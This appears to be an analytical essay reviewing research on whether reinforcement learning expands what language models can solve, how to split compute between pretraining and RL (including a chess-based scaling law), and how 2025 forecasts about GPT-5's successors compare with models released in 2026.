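An average score can hide changes in which problems a model solves, since it may gain some and lose others. To count both, Wu and colleagues recorded which questions each model solved at least once before RL and which it solved at least once after. They gave each model thousands of attempts per question on most tests, which covered mathematics, science, coding, logic puzzles and factual recall.

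| RL-trained model | Parameters | Solved before and after | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL, version 2 | 1.5 billion | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
| AceReason-Nemotron | 7 billion | 2,715 | 28 | 56 |
| Skywork-OR1 | 7 billion | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
| AceReason-Nemotron | 14 billion | 2,418 | 8 | 23 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 14 billion | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |

Some of this is chance, since a question that a model solves on average once in 4,096 attempts will be solved in only 63% of samples of that size. But chance alone should produce about as many gains as losses, and every model in the table lost more than it gained.

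ProRL matters most here because it was an attempt to show the opposite. Nvidia ran RL for much longer than usual, on many kinds of task, with measures to keep the model's answers varied, and argued that prolonged training expands what a model can solve. *The Invisible Leash?* is hardly a hostile review, since four of the eight people who wrote it had also worked on ProRL. It did find tasks where ProRL kept its lead over the base model at the largest number of attempts tried, including one of the graph-colouring puzzles. Of version 2's 48 gains, 39 were outside mathematics. On a puzzle about counting animals' legs, however, the earlier version scored 28% to the base model's 4% with one attempt, but 30% to the base model's 40% with 1,024.

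ProRL started from a model into which DeepSeek had already distilled R1. According to Yue and colleagues, distillation widens the range of problems a model can solve, so RL had less left to add. But Wu and colleagues tested a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model that began with many more unsolved mathematics problems. With 256 attempts at each problem, the model after RL solved 83 that it could not solve before, and failed on 104 that it had solved before RL.

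The losses seem to come from RL itself, since fine-tuning on the same data largely avoided them. Wu and colleagues trained the same Qwen base on the same mathematics dataset, separately with RL and with fine-tuning. On the Minerva benchmark, the RL version scored higher with one attempt per problem (41% to 36%) but lower with 256 attempts (55% to 67%).

### New combinations of old skills

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) offer a different explanation for flat pass@k curves. They argue that if the base model can already solve most of a test given enough tries, RL gives it little incentive to learn anything new. They therefore built a task that no base model could have seen.

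The team wrote 25 functions that alter a string of letters and gave them meaningless names. One removes repeated letters and another removes vowels, so applying them in that order turns "tiheass" into "ths". They taught Llama 3.1 8B what each function does on its own. They then ran RL on problems that combined two functions, rewarding only correct final answers. Finally, they tested the model on functions it had never combined during RL.

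Accuracy on chains of three functions rose from about 5% to 30%, and on chains of four from 1% to 15%, although RL had included no chains that long. On chains of five, the RL-trained model's lead in pass@k also grew with more attempts, from 4 points with one attempt to about 25 points with 1,024. On the easiest problems, its lead shrank with more attempts, as Yue and colleagues had reported. Fine-tuning the model on its own correct solutions to the same two-function problems did far worse, never exceeding 2.6% on chains of three.

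The training problems have to require models to combine skills. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained with RL on separate mathematical skills often scored above 69% on each skill but mostly failed when a problem needed two at once. Yuan and colleagues reply that the training had never rewarded combining skills, and their own model also failed at long chains when RL covered only single functions. *Composition-RL* (2026) applies the idea to ordinary mathematics by joining two problems so that the answer to the first becomes part of the second. Training on these pairs raised accuracy on chains of three problems from 40% to 69% for a model with 4 billion parameters and from 58% to 78% for one with 30 billion.

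The base must also supply the component skills. When Yuan and colleagues tested their string-trained model on a number puzzle, it did much better than before if it had already learned the basic arithmetic moves, and failed completely if it had not. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) reaches the same conclusion.

In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught versions of a small Qwen model to solve arithmetic puzzles by working forwards from the start, backwards from the result, or either way at random. With RL on longer puzzles, the models that knew one method stalled at about 60% and 50%, while the model that knew both passed 95% because it learned which method suited which puzzle. No run produced a third method, which seems to contradict the findings above. But much of the disagreement is over the word "new", because Yuan and colleagues call the chaining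 of known steps a new skill, while Krishnamurthy and colleagues class it as an improvement to an old strategy. Both teams found that RL can make hard problems solvable when the base has the component skills.

Agents that use tools may be a natural case of such combination. Zhai and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions that need two searches in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. With 64 attempts at each of 100 questions, the RL-trained agent answered five that the original model could not and failed one that the original could answer. This is weak evidence of improvement, because if gains and losses were equally likely, six changes would split at least this unevenly about 22% of the time. On mathematics problems, which were not part of the training, the same agent gained three and lost three. There is stronger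 evidence that RL did better than fine-tuning on the same 200 training questions. The RL-trained agent solved nine of the sequential questions that the fine-tuned one did not, and missed only one that the fine-tuned one solved.

### Problems that earn no reward

A model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail, so RL can make almost no use of problems the model solves very rarely or never. If a model solves a problem once in 100,000 attempts and makes its attempts in groups of 16, only about one group in 6,250 will contain a success. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) calls these all-failed groups a blind spot, because the problems just outside a model's reach are the ones it most needs to learn from.

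Partial credit is one way around this. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, turned an old Flash game about sorting robots into programming puzzles in a syntax they invented. A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters solved none of the puzzles in one family, even with 128 attempts at each. RL that rewarded only complete solutions made no progress. The team then rewarded the model for each test case a program passed, which raised the share of complete solutions slightly, though it stayed below 1%. When they switched back to all-or-nothing rewards, accuracy barely changed for about 450 steps, then rose sharply to nearly 100%.

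This is the clearest case of RL taking a model from complete failure on a task to mastery without a teacher. The method requires tasks that allow partial credit, such as programs checked by multiple tests, rather than tasks with a single numerical answer. The trained models also handled harder and recombined versions of familiar tasks, but did badly when a task required a different kind of approach.

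A lab can also show the model a few solutions before RL. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) tested this on chains of four string functions. RL alone stayed below 3% accuracy. A supervised warm-up reached about 40%, and RL then raised that to about 50%, with half the training tokens.

Cai and colleagues combined such a warm-up with a curriculum, in which researchers deliberately choose how hard the training problems are at each stage. They ran three rounds of the same steps on five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters.

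1. The model makes up to 256 attempts at each training problem, and the team sorts the problems by how many attempts the first success takes. The easiest group falls at the first attempt, and the hardest, called "Beyond", survives all 256.
2. A stronger model writes worked solutions to between 20 and 43 problems near or past the edge of what the model can solve, and the team fine-tunes the model on them.
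3. The team runs GRPO on a range of difficulty that leans towards the hard end but still includes enough problems that the model sometimes solves.

The tests were the 2024 and 2025 AIME and MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. Compared with the starting models, ordinary RL lowered the average pass@256 by 0.5 points, and the curriculum raised it by 9.8. The curriculum's gain averaged about 12 points on each AIME, where one problem is worth 3.3 points, and 5.5 on MATH500. Results varied a lot between models. Llama's pass@256 on MATH500 was 73.6% before training, 55.4% with ordinary RL and 88.0% with the curriculum. For Qwen3-8B, ordinary RL beat the curriculum on two of the three tests.

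The ordering of problems can't be credited with all of this, because every round also included a teacher's solutions, and the main comparison has no model that got the ordering without the teacher, or the teacher without the RL. Yue and colleagues had already found that distillation extends what a model can do, so the result fits their view quite well. It took surprisingly little teaching, about 60 to 100 worked solutions per model over the three rounds.

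Some of the starting scores also look too low. One of the five models was the distilled DeepSeek model that Wen and colleagues had relied on to judge AIME reasoning, yet here it solved none of the 2024 AIME problems with one attempt per problem and only 16.7% with 256. A limit on answer length or a formatting problem may have lowered its score. If so, part of the improvement could come from learning to finish an answer in the expected form.

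### What a ceiling would mean for a lab

Customers mostly see pass@1. On one graph-colouring task in Wu and colleagues' tests, ProRL answered 96% of questions correctly at the first attempt, while the model it started from answered 12%. Given 2,048 attempts, both reached 100%. By the strict test RL had added nothing, but the ProRL model is far more useful for colouring graphs. Even with a program to pick out the right answer, raising a model's success rate from 1% to 50% cuts the average number of attempts needed from 100 to two. Without such a program, as is usual in office work or research, one correct answer among a hundred wrong ones is of very little use.

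The RL-trained models were also still far below the base's ceiling. In Yue and colleagues' tests, the gap between those models' pass@1 and the base's pass@256 stayed above 40 points for all six RL algorithms. A lab in 2025 could therefore have accepted their whole argument, kept its base and still expected large gains from RL. Their findings are compatible with Greenblatt's guess about how OpenAI saw its marginal returns, but they also suggest that those returns would shrink as pass@1 approached what the base could do.

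In the optimists' experiments, RL combined skills that the model had learned in earlier training. RL can find more combinations when a model has more of these skills, so the base remains just as important. This is another reason to expect a better base to raise b in the two-term model.

It is uncertain how far these findings apply to GPT-5. Wen and colleagues note that the cost of RL has kept most studies to models with at most 32 billion parameters, and many of the runs here were tiny. Zhai and colleagues trained on 200 problems, and Krishnamurthy and colleagues on about 1,000. A frontier base model solves more problems at least occasionally, and a lab that can run a hundred times as many attempts will find successes that are a hundred times rarer, so fewer problems would yield no reward at all. But longer training may also narrow a model further. Wu and colleagues saw gains in coverage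 on two tests partway through training turn into losses by the end.

Frontier labs don't rely on RL alone. DeepSeek fine-tunes and distils between and after its RL runs, and if a few dozen worked solutions can extend the range of problems a small model can solve, the limits of pure RL may not apply to a lab that combines methods. Cai and colleagues could get those solutions from a stronger model, but a lab whose own model is already the best available would need human experts, or a better model it had trained itself, perhaps on a larger base.

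## Experiments that vary pretraining and reinforcement learning together

To divide its compute well between pretraining and RL, a lab needs to know how much RL would add to a base it hasn't trained yet. Most of the experiments in the last two sections varied only the RL applied to a finished base, so they don't show this. Testing it directly requires pretraining many models from scratch and running RL on each, which would cost far too much at anything near GPT-5's size. Researchers have done this with very small models, most thoroughly with chess.

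### Chess as a stand-in for language

Jingyan Shen, Ang Li and colleagues report the experiment in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*. They chose chess because small networks can play it reasonably well, a program can check every move, and the researchers control everything the model has seen. Their models go through the same training stages as a language model, but learn from chess moves instead of words.

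1. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in human games from the website Lichess. Each move takes four tokens, for the piece, its starting square, its destination and any special feature such as castling. The whole vocabulary has 81 tokens.
2. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to write out several possible continuations of a position before it commits to a move. Another small chess model supplies the continuations, and a chess engine picks the best one as the answer.
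3. In RL, the model tries puzzles that have a single correct line of play. It earns 1 if all its moves are right and 0 otherwise, and GRPO compares eight attempts at each puzzle.

The team pretrained models at ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters. The main RL experiments used four of these sizes, with 20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters. The team took versions of each with different amounts of pretraining, fine-tuned them all the same way, and ran 1,000 to 5,000 steps of RL, which gave 36 combinations of pretraining and RL. Even for a 50-million-parameter model, 2,000 steps of RL take about 160 hours of H200 chip time.

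### A law for both stages

Over the range the team measured, each model's score rose roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of its RL compute. A straight line has a height and a slope, and Shen and colleagues found that they could predict both from the pretraining:

R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log C_RL − log C_ref)

R is pass@1 on puzzles of intermediate difficulty, and L is the pretraining loss on human games. N is the number of parameters, T the number of pretraining tokens and C_RL the RL compute. C_ref is a reference amount of compute, fixed at 10²⁰ FLOP. When C_RL equals C_ref, the bracket is zero, so f(L) is the score that a model with loss L should reach after that much RL. The slope g, like b in the two-term model, is the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute, but g depends on the pretrained base.

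The team fitted f as an exponential curve, f(L) = 0.031 + 130 × e^(−12.85L), and fitted another curve to the scores before RL. Comparing the two curves at a few values of the loss L shows how much the pretrained base matters.

| Pretraining loss | Score before RL | Score after 10²⁰ FLOP of RL | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 4% | 9% | 5 points |
| 0.55 | 6% | 14% | 8 points |
| 0.50 | 10% | 24% | 14 points |

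The same RL compute adds nearly three times as much to the best of these bases as to the worst. The middle column is less reliable because loss explains only 70% of the variation in scores before RL, compared with 98% afterwards.

A rank correlation measures how well two orderings agree, and a value of 1 in magnitude means a perfect match. Between pretraining loss and the score after RL, it was 0.93 in magnitude at a reference compute of 10¹⁶ FLOP and 0.99 at 10²⁰. The higher figure is slightly less reliable than it looks because it relies partly on extrapolation. Even if every attempt by a 20-million-parameter model had run to the length limit, 5,000 steps would have used less than 10¹⁹ FLOP, so its score at 10²⁰ comes from extending a fitted line to more than ten times the compute it actually used.

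The slope, which is the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute, is harder to predict. It correlated at 0.84 with the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens, and adding model size improved the prediction. When the team refitted the law with one model size left out at a time, ten times as many tokens raised the slope by 1.6 to 1.9 points, and ten times as many parameters raised it by 0.4 to 1.4 points.

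RL scores tend to follow an S-curve, which may explain some of this steepening. A weak model is still on the flat early part, where extra RL improves its score little, while a stronger one has reached the steep middle. The pattern broke down on the easiest puzzles because the 200- and 680-million-parameter models were soon close to the maximum score. The law therefore describes tasks that a model can partly do, and Shen and colleagues present it as a local trend.

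They also tested the law by leaving out one run at a time and predicting its scores. The typical error was 1.9 points, or 1.0 when they supplied the run's actual pretraining loss. When they left out all the 680-million-parameter models, the error for that size rose to 4.8 points, which is a better guide to the error to expect when extrapolating to larger models.

### The best share for RL

For each total compute budget, some split between pretraining and RL gives the best score. The team recorded RL's share of the compute in each of these best splits. For the 20-million-parameter model, that share rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. With a small budget, starting RL sooner did not make up for a weaker base.

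That rise occurs partly because the model's size was held fixed. A network of 20 million parameters can learn only so much from more games, so extra pretraining soon brings little and RL becomes the better use of compute. Because a lab can also build a larger network, the team combined its law with a Chinchilla-style formula for chess and searched for the best size, token count and RL budget together. The best RL share then rose less steeply, from about 20% when the best model had 50 million parameters to about 28% at 680 million, so most of the compute still went to pretraining.

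The two chess figures, 20% and 28%, are RL's shares of training FLOP. By Nesov's estimate of how slowly chips run in RL, 20% of the FLOP would take half of the chip time, and 28% would take about 61%. If xAI was counting chip time when it said Grok 4's RL matched its pretraining, RL's share of Grok 4's FLOP was close to the lower chess figure, though probably by coincidence.

The exact percentages are not very reliable. A range of splits near the optimum has predicted scores within half a point of the best, while the law's error is about two points. The upward trend is more reliable, because the whole range of good splits moves up as the budget grows.

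A rising RL share also doesn't fit the simple two-term model, in which the best ratio of pretraining to RL never changes. For the share to rise, gains from pretraining must fall or gains from RL must grow, and chess seems to have both. By the team's fit, ten times as much pretraining compute removes 44% of the reducible loss in chess, compared with about 34% for text. Chess models therefore approach the limit of what they can learn from pretraining sooner, and the shift towards RL could well be slower in language.

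### Better first answers, little more coverage

These results are all for pass@1. When the models had 16 attempts at each puzzle (pass@16), RL raised the score of the 20-million-parameter model, mostly near the start, but the larger models' scores stayed nearly flat and sometimes fell slightly. Extra pretraining often raised pass@16 more than spending the same compute on RL. The best way for a lab to split compute between pretraining and RL therefore depends on whether it needs one reliable answer or can use a program to pick the right answer from many.

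Chess also lets researchers measure how RL changes the probability a model gives to every legal move. Shen and colleagues compared these probabilities before and after 750 steps of RL on a 50-million-parameter model. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that were already among the model's top three. As the puzzles got harder, RL more often lifted a correct move into the top three from a probability below 5%, but it also more often strengthened wrong moves.

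In one hard puzzle, the pretrained model assigned about 95% probability to a wrong move and almost none to the right one. Fine-tuning spread the probability over many moves. RL then made the right move the most likely one, though another wrong move kept a sizeable probability.

If RL only sharpened the model's existing preferences, raising all its old probabilities to some common power and rescaling them should roughly reproduce the new ones. The best such power, 1.35, closed only 17% of the gap between the old and new probabilities. Allowing each position its own power typically closed about half of it. RL therefore did more than sharpen, but this doesn't fully support either side of the dispute over whether RL can exceed its base. RL found rare correct moves, yet it also reinforced enough wrong ones that coverage hardly grew.

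Every RL run in the chess experiments came after fine-tuning, which may partly explain the results. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (Bansal, Mohri and colleagues, 2026) applied RL to unfinished versions of a language model with 1 billion parameters, some of them fine-tuned first. On school word problems, RL applied directly to the base raised both pass@1 and pass@32, while RL after fine-tuning raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. The paper suggests that a fine-tuned model has already seen solutions to the training questions, so RL mostly refines those solutions and explores less.

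Coverage can also grow during RL in a commercial model. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), about a coding model from the software company Cursor, says that average and best-of-several scores both rose throughout RL. The run used only one base model, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement depended on pretraining.

### The same test with language

The chess team repeated its experiment with a language model of 1 billion parameters. It saved 14 versions with between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens of pretraining, then gave each the same fine-tuning on worked solutions and up to 3,000 steps of RL on mathematics problems. On 500 new problems, bases with a lower loss again scored higher after RL, and those with more pretraining improved faster. But 70% of the pretraining text was mathematical, and the team, which tested only one model size, did not work out the best split between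 pretraining and RL.

For *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) had already trained more than 100 language models, mostly with 1 or 4 billion parameters, through every stage from pretraining on general web text to RL. The table gives the models' accuracy on mathematics problems with one attempt at each problem. Each model in the table also had continued pretraining on 50 billion tokens, most of them mathematical.

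| Parameters | General pretraining tokens | After fine-tuning | After RL | Gain from RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 80 billion | 12.1% | 18.0% | 5.9 points |
| 1 billion | 160 billion | 12.8% | 17.5% | 4.7 points |
| 1 billion | 320 billion | 14.1% | 20.1% | 6.0 points |
| 4 billion | 80 billion | 11.3% | 15.7% | 4.4 points |
| 4 billion | 160 billion | 22.0% | 27.8% | 5.8 points |

RL added about the same to every base. Before RL, the last model was nearly twice as accurate as the one above it, but its gain from RL was only 1.4 points larger. On this evidence, the effects of general pretraining and RL are closer to additive than multiplicative. Increasing the smaller model's general training text from 80 billion to 320 billion tokens also raised its final score by only about two points. Qi and colleagues report that returns fade at 80 to 160 tokens per parameter.

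Shen and colleagues think their law explains this levelling off. If the score after RL follows pretraining loss, and loss falls more and more slowly, the score must level off too. That is plausible for the mathematics scores, but it doesn't explain why some of the scores in *EvoLM* on subjects outside the training got worse beyond 160 billion tokens.

The result changes when the extra pretraining is closely related to the task. Qi and colleagues varied the amount of mathematical text in continued pretraining and found that RL's gain tended to grow with it. Without any such text, the model scored worse on several measures after RL than after fine-tuning alone. Bansal and colleagues saw the same thing on competition mathematics when they mixed 10 billion tokens of text heavy in mathematics and reasoning into the pretraining of their 1-billion-parameter model. RL then improved the model by much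 more than it had without the added text. A model four times as large, trained on the original mix, started from a higher score but gained no more from RL.

The larger model may have been pretrained on too little text, at 12.5 tokens per parameter. In *EvoLM*, the model with 4 billion parameters was no better than the one with 1 billion when both were pretrained on 80 billion tokens, but it was much better at 160 billion. Size seems to help RL only when the model has had enough pretraining.

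Much larger models support this. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, ran RL on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, which Alibaba had already pretrained. They describe the share of problems a model gets wrong, E, by a straight line on logarithmic scales:

log E = −k(N) × log C + constant, where k(N) = K / (1 + N₀/N)

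Here C is RL compute, K is the steepest slope possible, and N₀ is the size at which a model reaches half that slope. The constant differs for each size. A higher k means that each tenfold increase in RL compute removes a larger fraction of the errors. Larger models had a higher k, but the advantage grew little beyond 32 billion parameters. At equal RL compute, the 32-billion-parameter model was at first ahead of the 72-billion-parameter model, because a smaller model gets more training steps from the same compute. Llama 3 models followed the same formula. Tan and colleagues did not pretrain any of these models, so they could not separate the effect of size from that of more text, and their compute figures leave out the compute used to pretrain the larger bases.

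### Training between the two stages

If closely related text makes RL work better, the midtraining stage between general pretraining and RL may be the best place to add compute. *PRISM* (2026) tested this on six model families. Midtraining raised the average over six benchmarks by 14 to 18 points, and RL then added another 8 to 12. RL without midtraining was much less effective, and most models trained that way still scored near zero on the AIME.

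In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) measured how much pretraining data from a particular setting a model needs before RL can improve it there. They trained models with 100 million parameters on artificial arithmetic problems, controlling the number of steps and the setting, such as a zoo or a school. When 0.1% or none of the pretraining examples came from a setting, RL on problems in that setting failed. When 1% did, all of them two-step problems, RL enabled the model to solve problems with 20 steps.

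The team then divided a fixed amount of compute between midtraining and RL. It counted one RL token as 5/3 of a midtraining token, because GRPO with a frozen copy of the model takes 5/3 as many operations per token as ordinary training. Pretraining had covered problems of up to ten steps. On problems with 11 to 14 steps, accuracy with one attempt was highest when RL got 20% of the compute. On problems with 15 to 20 steps, the models did better when RL got 80%. Even for one small model and one kind of arithmetic, the best share depended on how far the problems went beyond those covered in pretraining.

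The gains from midtraining don't always grow during RL. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) compared two versions of a coding model, one with an extra 100 billion tokens of midtraining. That version led by two points on SWE-bench Verified before RL and by 2.6 points after 20 steps of RL. According to the paper, a single test this short can't establish whether midtraining increases what RL can add.

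### A theory in which the share falls again

*An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (Patel, Confavreux and colleagues, 2026) studies a system simple enough to describe with equations. In this system, pretraining finds which features of the data carry useful information. The learner then makes a series of yes-or-no decisions. Supervised fine-tuning corrects each decision separately, though some of the corrections are wrong. RL gives a reward only if every decision is right.

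If each decision is right with probability P, a series of T decisions earns a reward with probability P^T. For six decisions, that is 1.6% when P is 50% and 53% when P is 90%. Raising P before RL begins, through either pretraining or fine-tuning, makes each RL attempt far more likely to earn a reward the model can learn from. A better base can therefore make RL more productive, at least until the model is nearly always right.

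In the theory of Patel, Confavreux and colleagues, the best division of compute among pretraining, fine-tuning and RL gives pretraining the largest share. As the budget grows, RL's share first rises and then falls, whereas in the chess experiments it rose steadily. The results probably differ because the chess team gave every model the same fine-tuning, so RL competed only with pretraining for compute. In the theory, longer fine-tuning also raises the level that RL eventually reaches, so at large budgets some of the compute goes to fine-tuning. The theory shows that a larger budget need not always mean a larger share for RL, but it uses one-layer networks and freezes what pretraining has learned, so it can't establish what happens in a real model.

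### What a neglected base costs

In the chess law, pretraining and RL each make the other more valuable, as in the two-term model with the extra term c·log(P)·log(R). Under this law, a lab that keeps adding RL to the same base falls behind a lab that improves both by a growing number of points. Its scores will also level off at a lower ceiling. The team ran RL on ten models with 20 million parameters for long enough to estimate their ceilings, which ranged from 12% to 47% and were higher for bases with lower pretraining loss.

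This limits what anyone can infer from GPT-5. OpenAI may have been right in early 2025 that an extra dollar would do more in RL than in pretraining, but spending more on RL would also have raised the value of its next pretraining run. Low marginal returns from pretraining at that point are therefore a poor guide to the returns a year later, after a large increase in RL. The chess law predicts the slowdown that Greenblatt described if a lab keeps adding RL without improving its base model.

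The results with language models support this less firmly. They all show that RL needs a base with the relevant skills, and several show that closely related text increases RL's gains. The evidence that more general web text also increases them is mixed, because RL's gain varied little in *EvoLM*. A lab might get much of the benefit from better data and midtraining without a much larger pretraining run.

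### From small models to frontier labs

The largest chess runs used about 10²⁰ FLOP of RL, and Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5's entire training used about 500,000 times as much. Shen and colleagues found that the best share of compute for RL rose between 50 million and 680 million parameters. If it kept rising at the same rate, it would be roughly half of all FLOP at GPT-5's scale. But that trend would have to hold over three times as many orders of magnitude as the range they measured, and they warn against using their numbers to predict language models.

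Chess is also unusually well suited to RL. Every puzzle has one right answer that a program can check instantly, and a model needs no knowledge of the world to find it. Much of what customers want from a language model is hard to check, and for that work it would make sense to spend a smaller share of the compute on RL. But a coding agent's tasks go well beyond what it saw in pretraining, and Zhang and colleagues' arithmetic suggests that such tasks need more RL.

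Pretraining loss may also be a worse guide to performance after RL outside controlled experiments. The chess models all learned from the same kind of games, so a lower loss meant a better player, but labs change their data from one model to the next. *Beyond Validation Loss* (2026), a paper on training robots, cites earlier work in which models with similar pretraining loss performed quite differently after fine-tuning. It also cites work in which pass@k with many attempts predicted results after RL better than accuracy after fine-tuning did. Bansal and colleagues likewise found that a base's pass@k indicated how well it would do after RL. A lab can measure pass@k on its own base before it starts a long RL run, but outsiders can't measure it for GPT-5's base because OpenAI has not released it.

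## Forecasts made in 2025 and the models of 2026

If only temporary problems kept GPT-5's base small, OpenAI's later models should have had better bases. Several people who wrote about GPT-5 in 2025 made forecasts that depend on whether those problems were temporary, and these forecasts can be tested against the models of the following 16 months.

### What the forecasters expected

In September 2025, Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use much more training compute than GPT-5 and probably more than GPT-4.5. It also thought that RL compute could not keep growing at its then-current rate for much more than a year, because RL would soon make up a large part of total training compute. It acknowledged that a shortage of pretraining text or RL environments might hold training compute down for longer.

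The first forecast concerns total compute. OpenAI could have fulfilled it by running far more RL on GPT-5's base, a route Epoch mentioned. In October, Transformer reported a stronger forecast from Epoch's researchers, who expected GPT-6 to use more *pretraining* compute than GPT-4.5.

Greenblatt's forecasts use the time horizon, a measure from the evaluation group METR. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled people to attempt more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. An AI agent then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve of its success rate against the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the curve predicts the agent will succeed half the time. GPT-5's was 2 hours 17 minutes. The horizon measures the difficulty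 of the tasks, and the agent usually finishes them much faster than a person.

In his August 2025 post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt put the historical doubling time of this horizon at about 210 days, falling to 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. He expected about 170 days over the next two years:

horizon after t days = 2.3 hours × 2^(t/170)

On that path, the horizon reaches two 40-hour working weeks after about 870 days, around the start of 2028, the date Greenblatt gave.

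In the same post, Greenblatt lowered his estimate of the chance that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to about 15%, and by the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%. At the beginning of 2025 he had thought that a big increase in RL might bring an eight-hour horizon by August, but GPT-5 reached little more than a quarter of that.

### Larger models return

Gemini 3, which Google released in November 2025, was the first major model to revive talk of pretraining. Google credited improvements in both pretraining and post-training but published no figures for either, so this shows only that one of OpenAI's rivals still found pretraining worth improving.

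OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026. The Next Web called it the company's first fully retrained base since GPT-4.5, without attributing the claim to OpenAI. OpenAI itself was vaguer, writing in *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) that "larger, more capable models are often slower to serve" but that GPT-5.5 was as fast as GPT-5.4. This implies that GPT-5.5 is a larger model but does not state it. OpenAI also said that it had designed GPT-5.5 for Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 racks, and had trained and served it on them.

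The price also suggests a larger model. GPT-5.5 cost $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, twice as much as GPT-5.4. Anthropic was charging $5 and $25 for Claude Opus 4.7, and Nesov inferred that the two models were roughly the same size. Nesov guessed that GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 were smaller, and that GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 were smaller still, perhaps with the same base as o3 or even GPT-4o.

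Nesov also thought that GPT-5.5 was about as large as GPT-4.5 and might even use the same pretrained network, with the RL it had missed in 2025. A March 2026 press report suggests that the network was new. It said that a model codenamed Spud had only recently finished pretraining, and Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* confirms that Spud was GPT-5.5. If both are accurate, OpenAI had little more than a month for RL and testing, so pretraining may have finished earlier than the March report implied.

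On either account, OpenAI moved its main product to a much larger base less than nine months after GPT-5. In *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, Nesov had predicted from the supply of hardware that GPT-5 would remain the flagship until OpenAI and Microsoft had built enough of the new racks, in mid to late 2026. The change came slightly early, but his reasoning held up well. If GPT-5.5 is about as large as GPT-4.5, the price of using a model of that size fell to a fifth in 14 months.

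Anthropic's Claude Mythos appears to be larger still. The preview version cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, five times as much as Opus 4.7. Anthropic has not published the model's size, and a company rationing a model may charge more than the model's running costs require. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June.

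In the spring Nesov also expected that, as newer racks arrived, the price of Mythos would fall to about $10 and $50 by the end of 2026, and that OpenAI might release a model of the same class at about that price by then. OpenAI presented GPT-6 Astra on 3 September at $10 and $50, according to *GPT-6 Astra* in the Italian magazine Digitalic. That was two and a half times the promotional price of GPT-5.6 Sol. In November Anthropic priced Claude Fable 5.2, the general release of its largest model, at $8 and $40, and OpenAI set the same prices for GPT-6.2 Astra.

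These matching prices support the idea that both companies now sell very large models, but competition would also produce identical prices. Price is therefore a poorer guide to the size of either model when the two match.

Even less is known about the bases of the November models. OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost. It attributed the savings partly to shorter outputs, which post-training can teach. The two models came out about ten weeks apart, too short a time for a pretraining run as long as GPT-4.5's unless OpenAI had started it before the first release. Anthropic says Fable 5.2 produces text up to 30% faster than Fable 5.1, according to thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. A smaller network, better serving software or newer chips could each explain that.

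### Did GPT-6 use more compute than GPT-4.5?

GPT-6 Astra tests Epoch's first forecast. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities* reports that OpenAI trained it on 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The Argentine news site Infobae says the chips are at OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, and that training took 90 to 120 days. Infobae estimates that the training cost $500 million to $1 billion, at $2.50 to $3.50 per chip-hour, which is more than Epoch's figure for GPT-4.5.

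Neither report contains an estimate in FLOP, but the chip count allows a rough one. A Blackwell chip can do about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. The table uses the earlier assumptions that chips run at 30% of peak speed in pretraining and at a quarter of that speed in RL.

| How OpenAI used the chips | 90 days | 120 days |
|---|---|---|
| All pretraining | 5.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 7.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
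| Half the time on each stage | 3.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 4.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| All RL | 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 1.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP |

The hardware estimate for GPT-4.5 was 0.9 to 4.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch's forecast that GPT-6 would use more training compute than GPT-4.5 looks right but isn't certain, because the lowest figures for GPT-6 fall within that range. The forecast that GPT-6 would also use more than GPT-5 is more likely to be right, because every figure in the table is at least three times Epoch's estimate for GPT-5.

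The stronger version, about pretraining alone, remains open. OpenAI credited GPT-6 Astra to both pretraining and RL, but we can't tell from the number of chips and days how the company divided them between the two. If GPT-4.5 took 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, near the middle of its range, GPT-6's pretraining would have needed between a quarter and a third of the model's chip time to exceed that. It is also unclear whether the 90 to 120 days cover both stages. SemiAnalysis reported that OpenAI had used Abilene for GPT-5.5's RL. If OpenAI did the same for GPT-6, pretraining took place elsewhere and these figures don't include it.

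Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, expects OpenAI to use 400,000 chips for its next model. Infobae notes that he did not say when the run would start or how long it would last.

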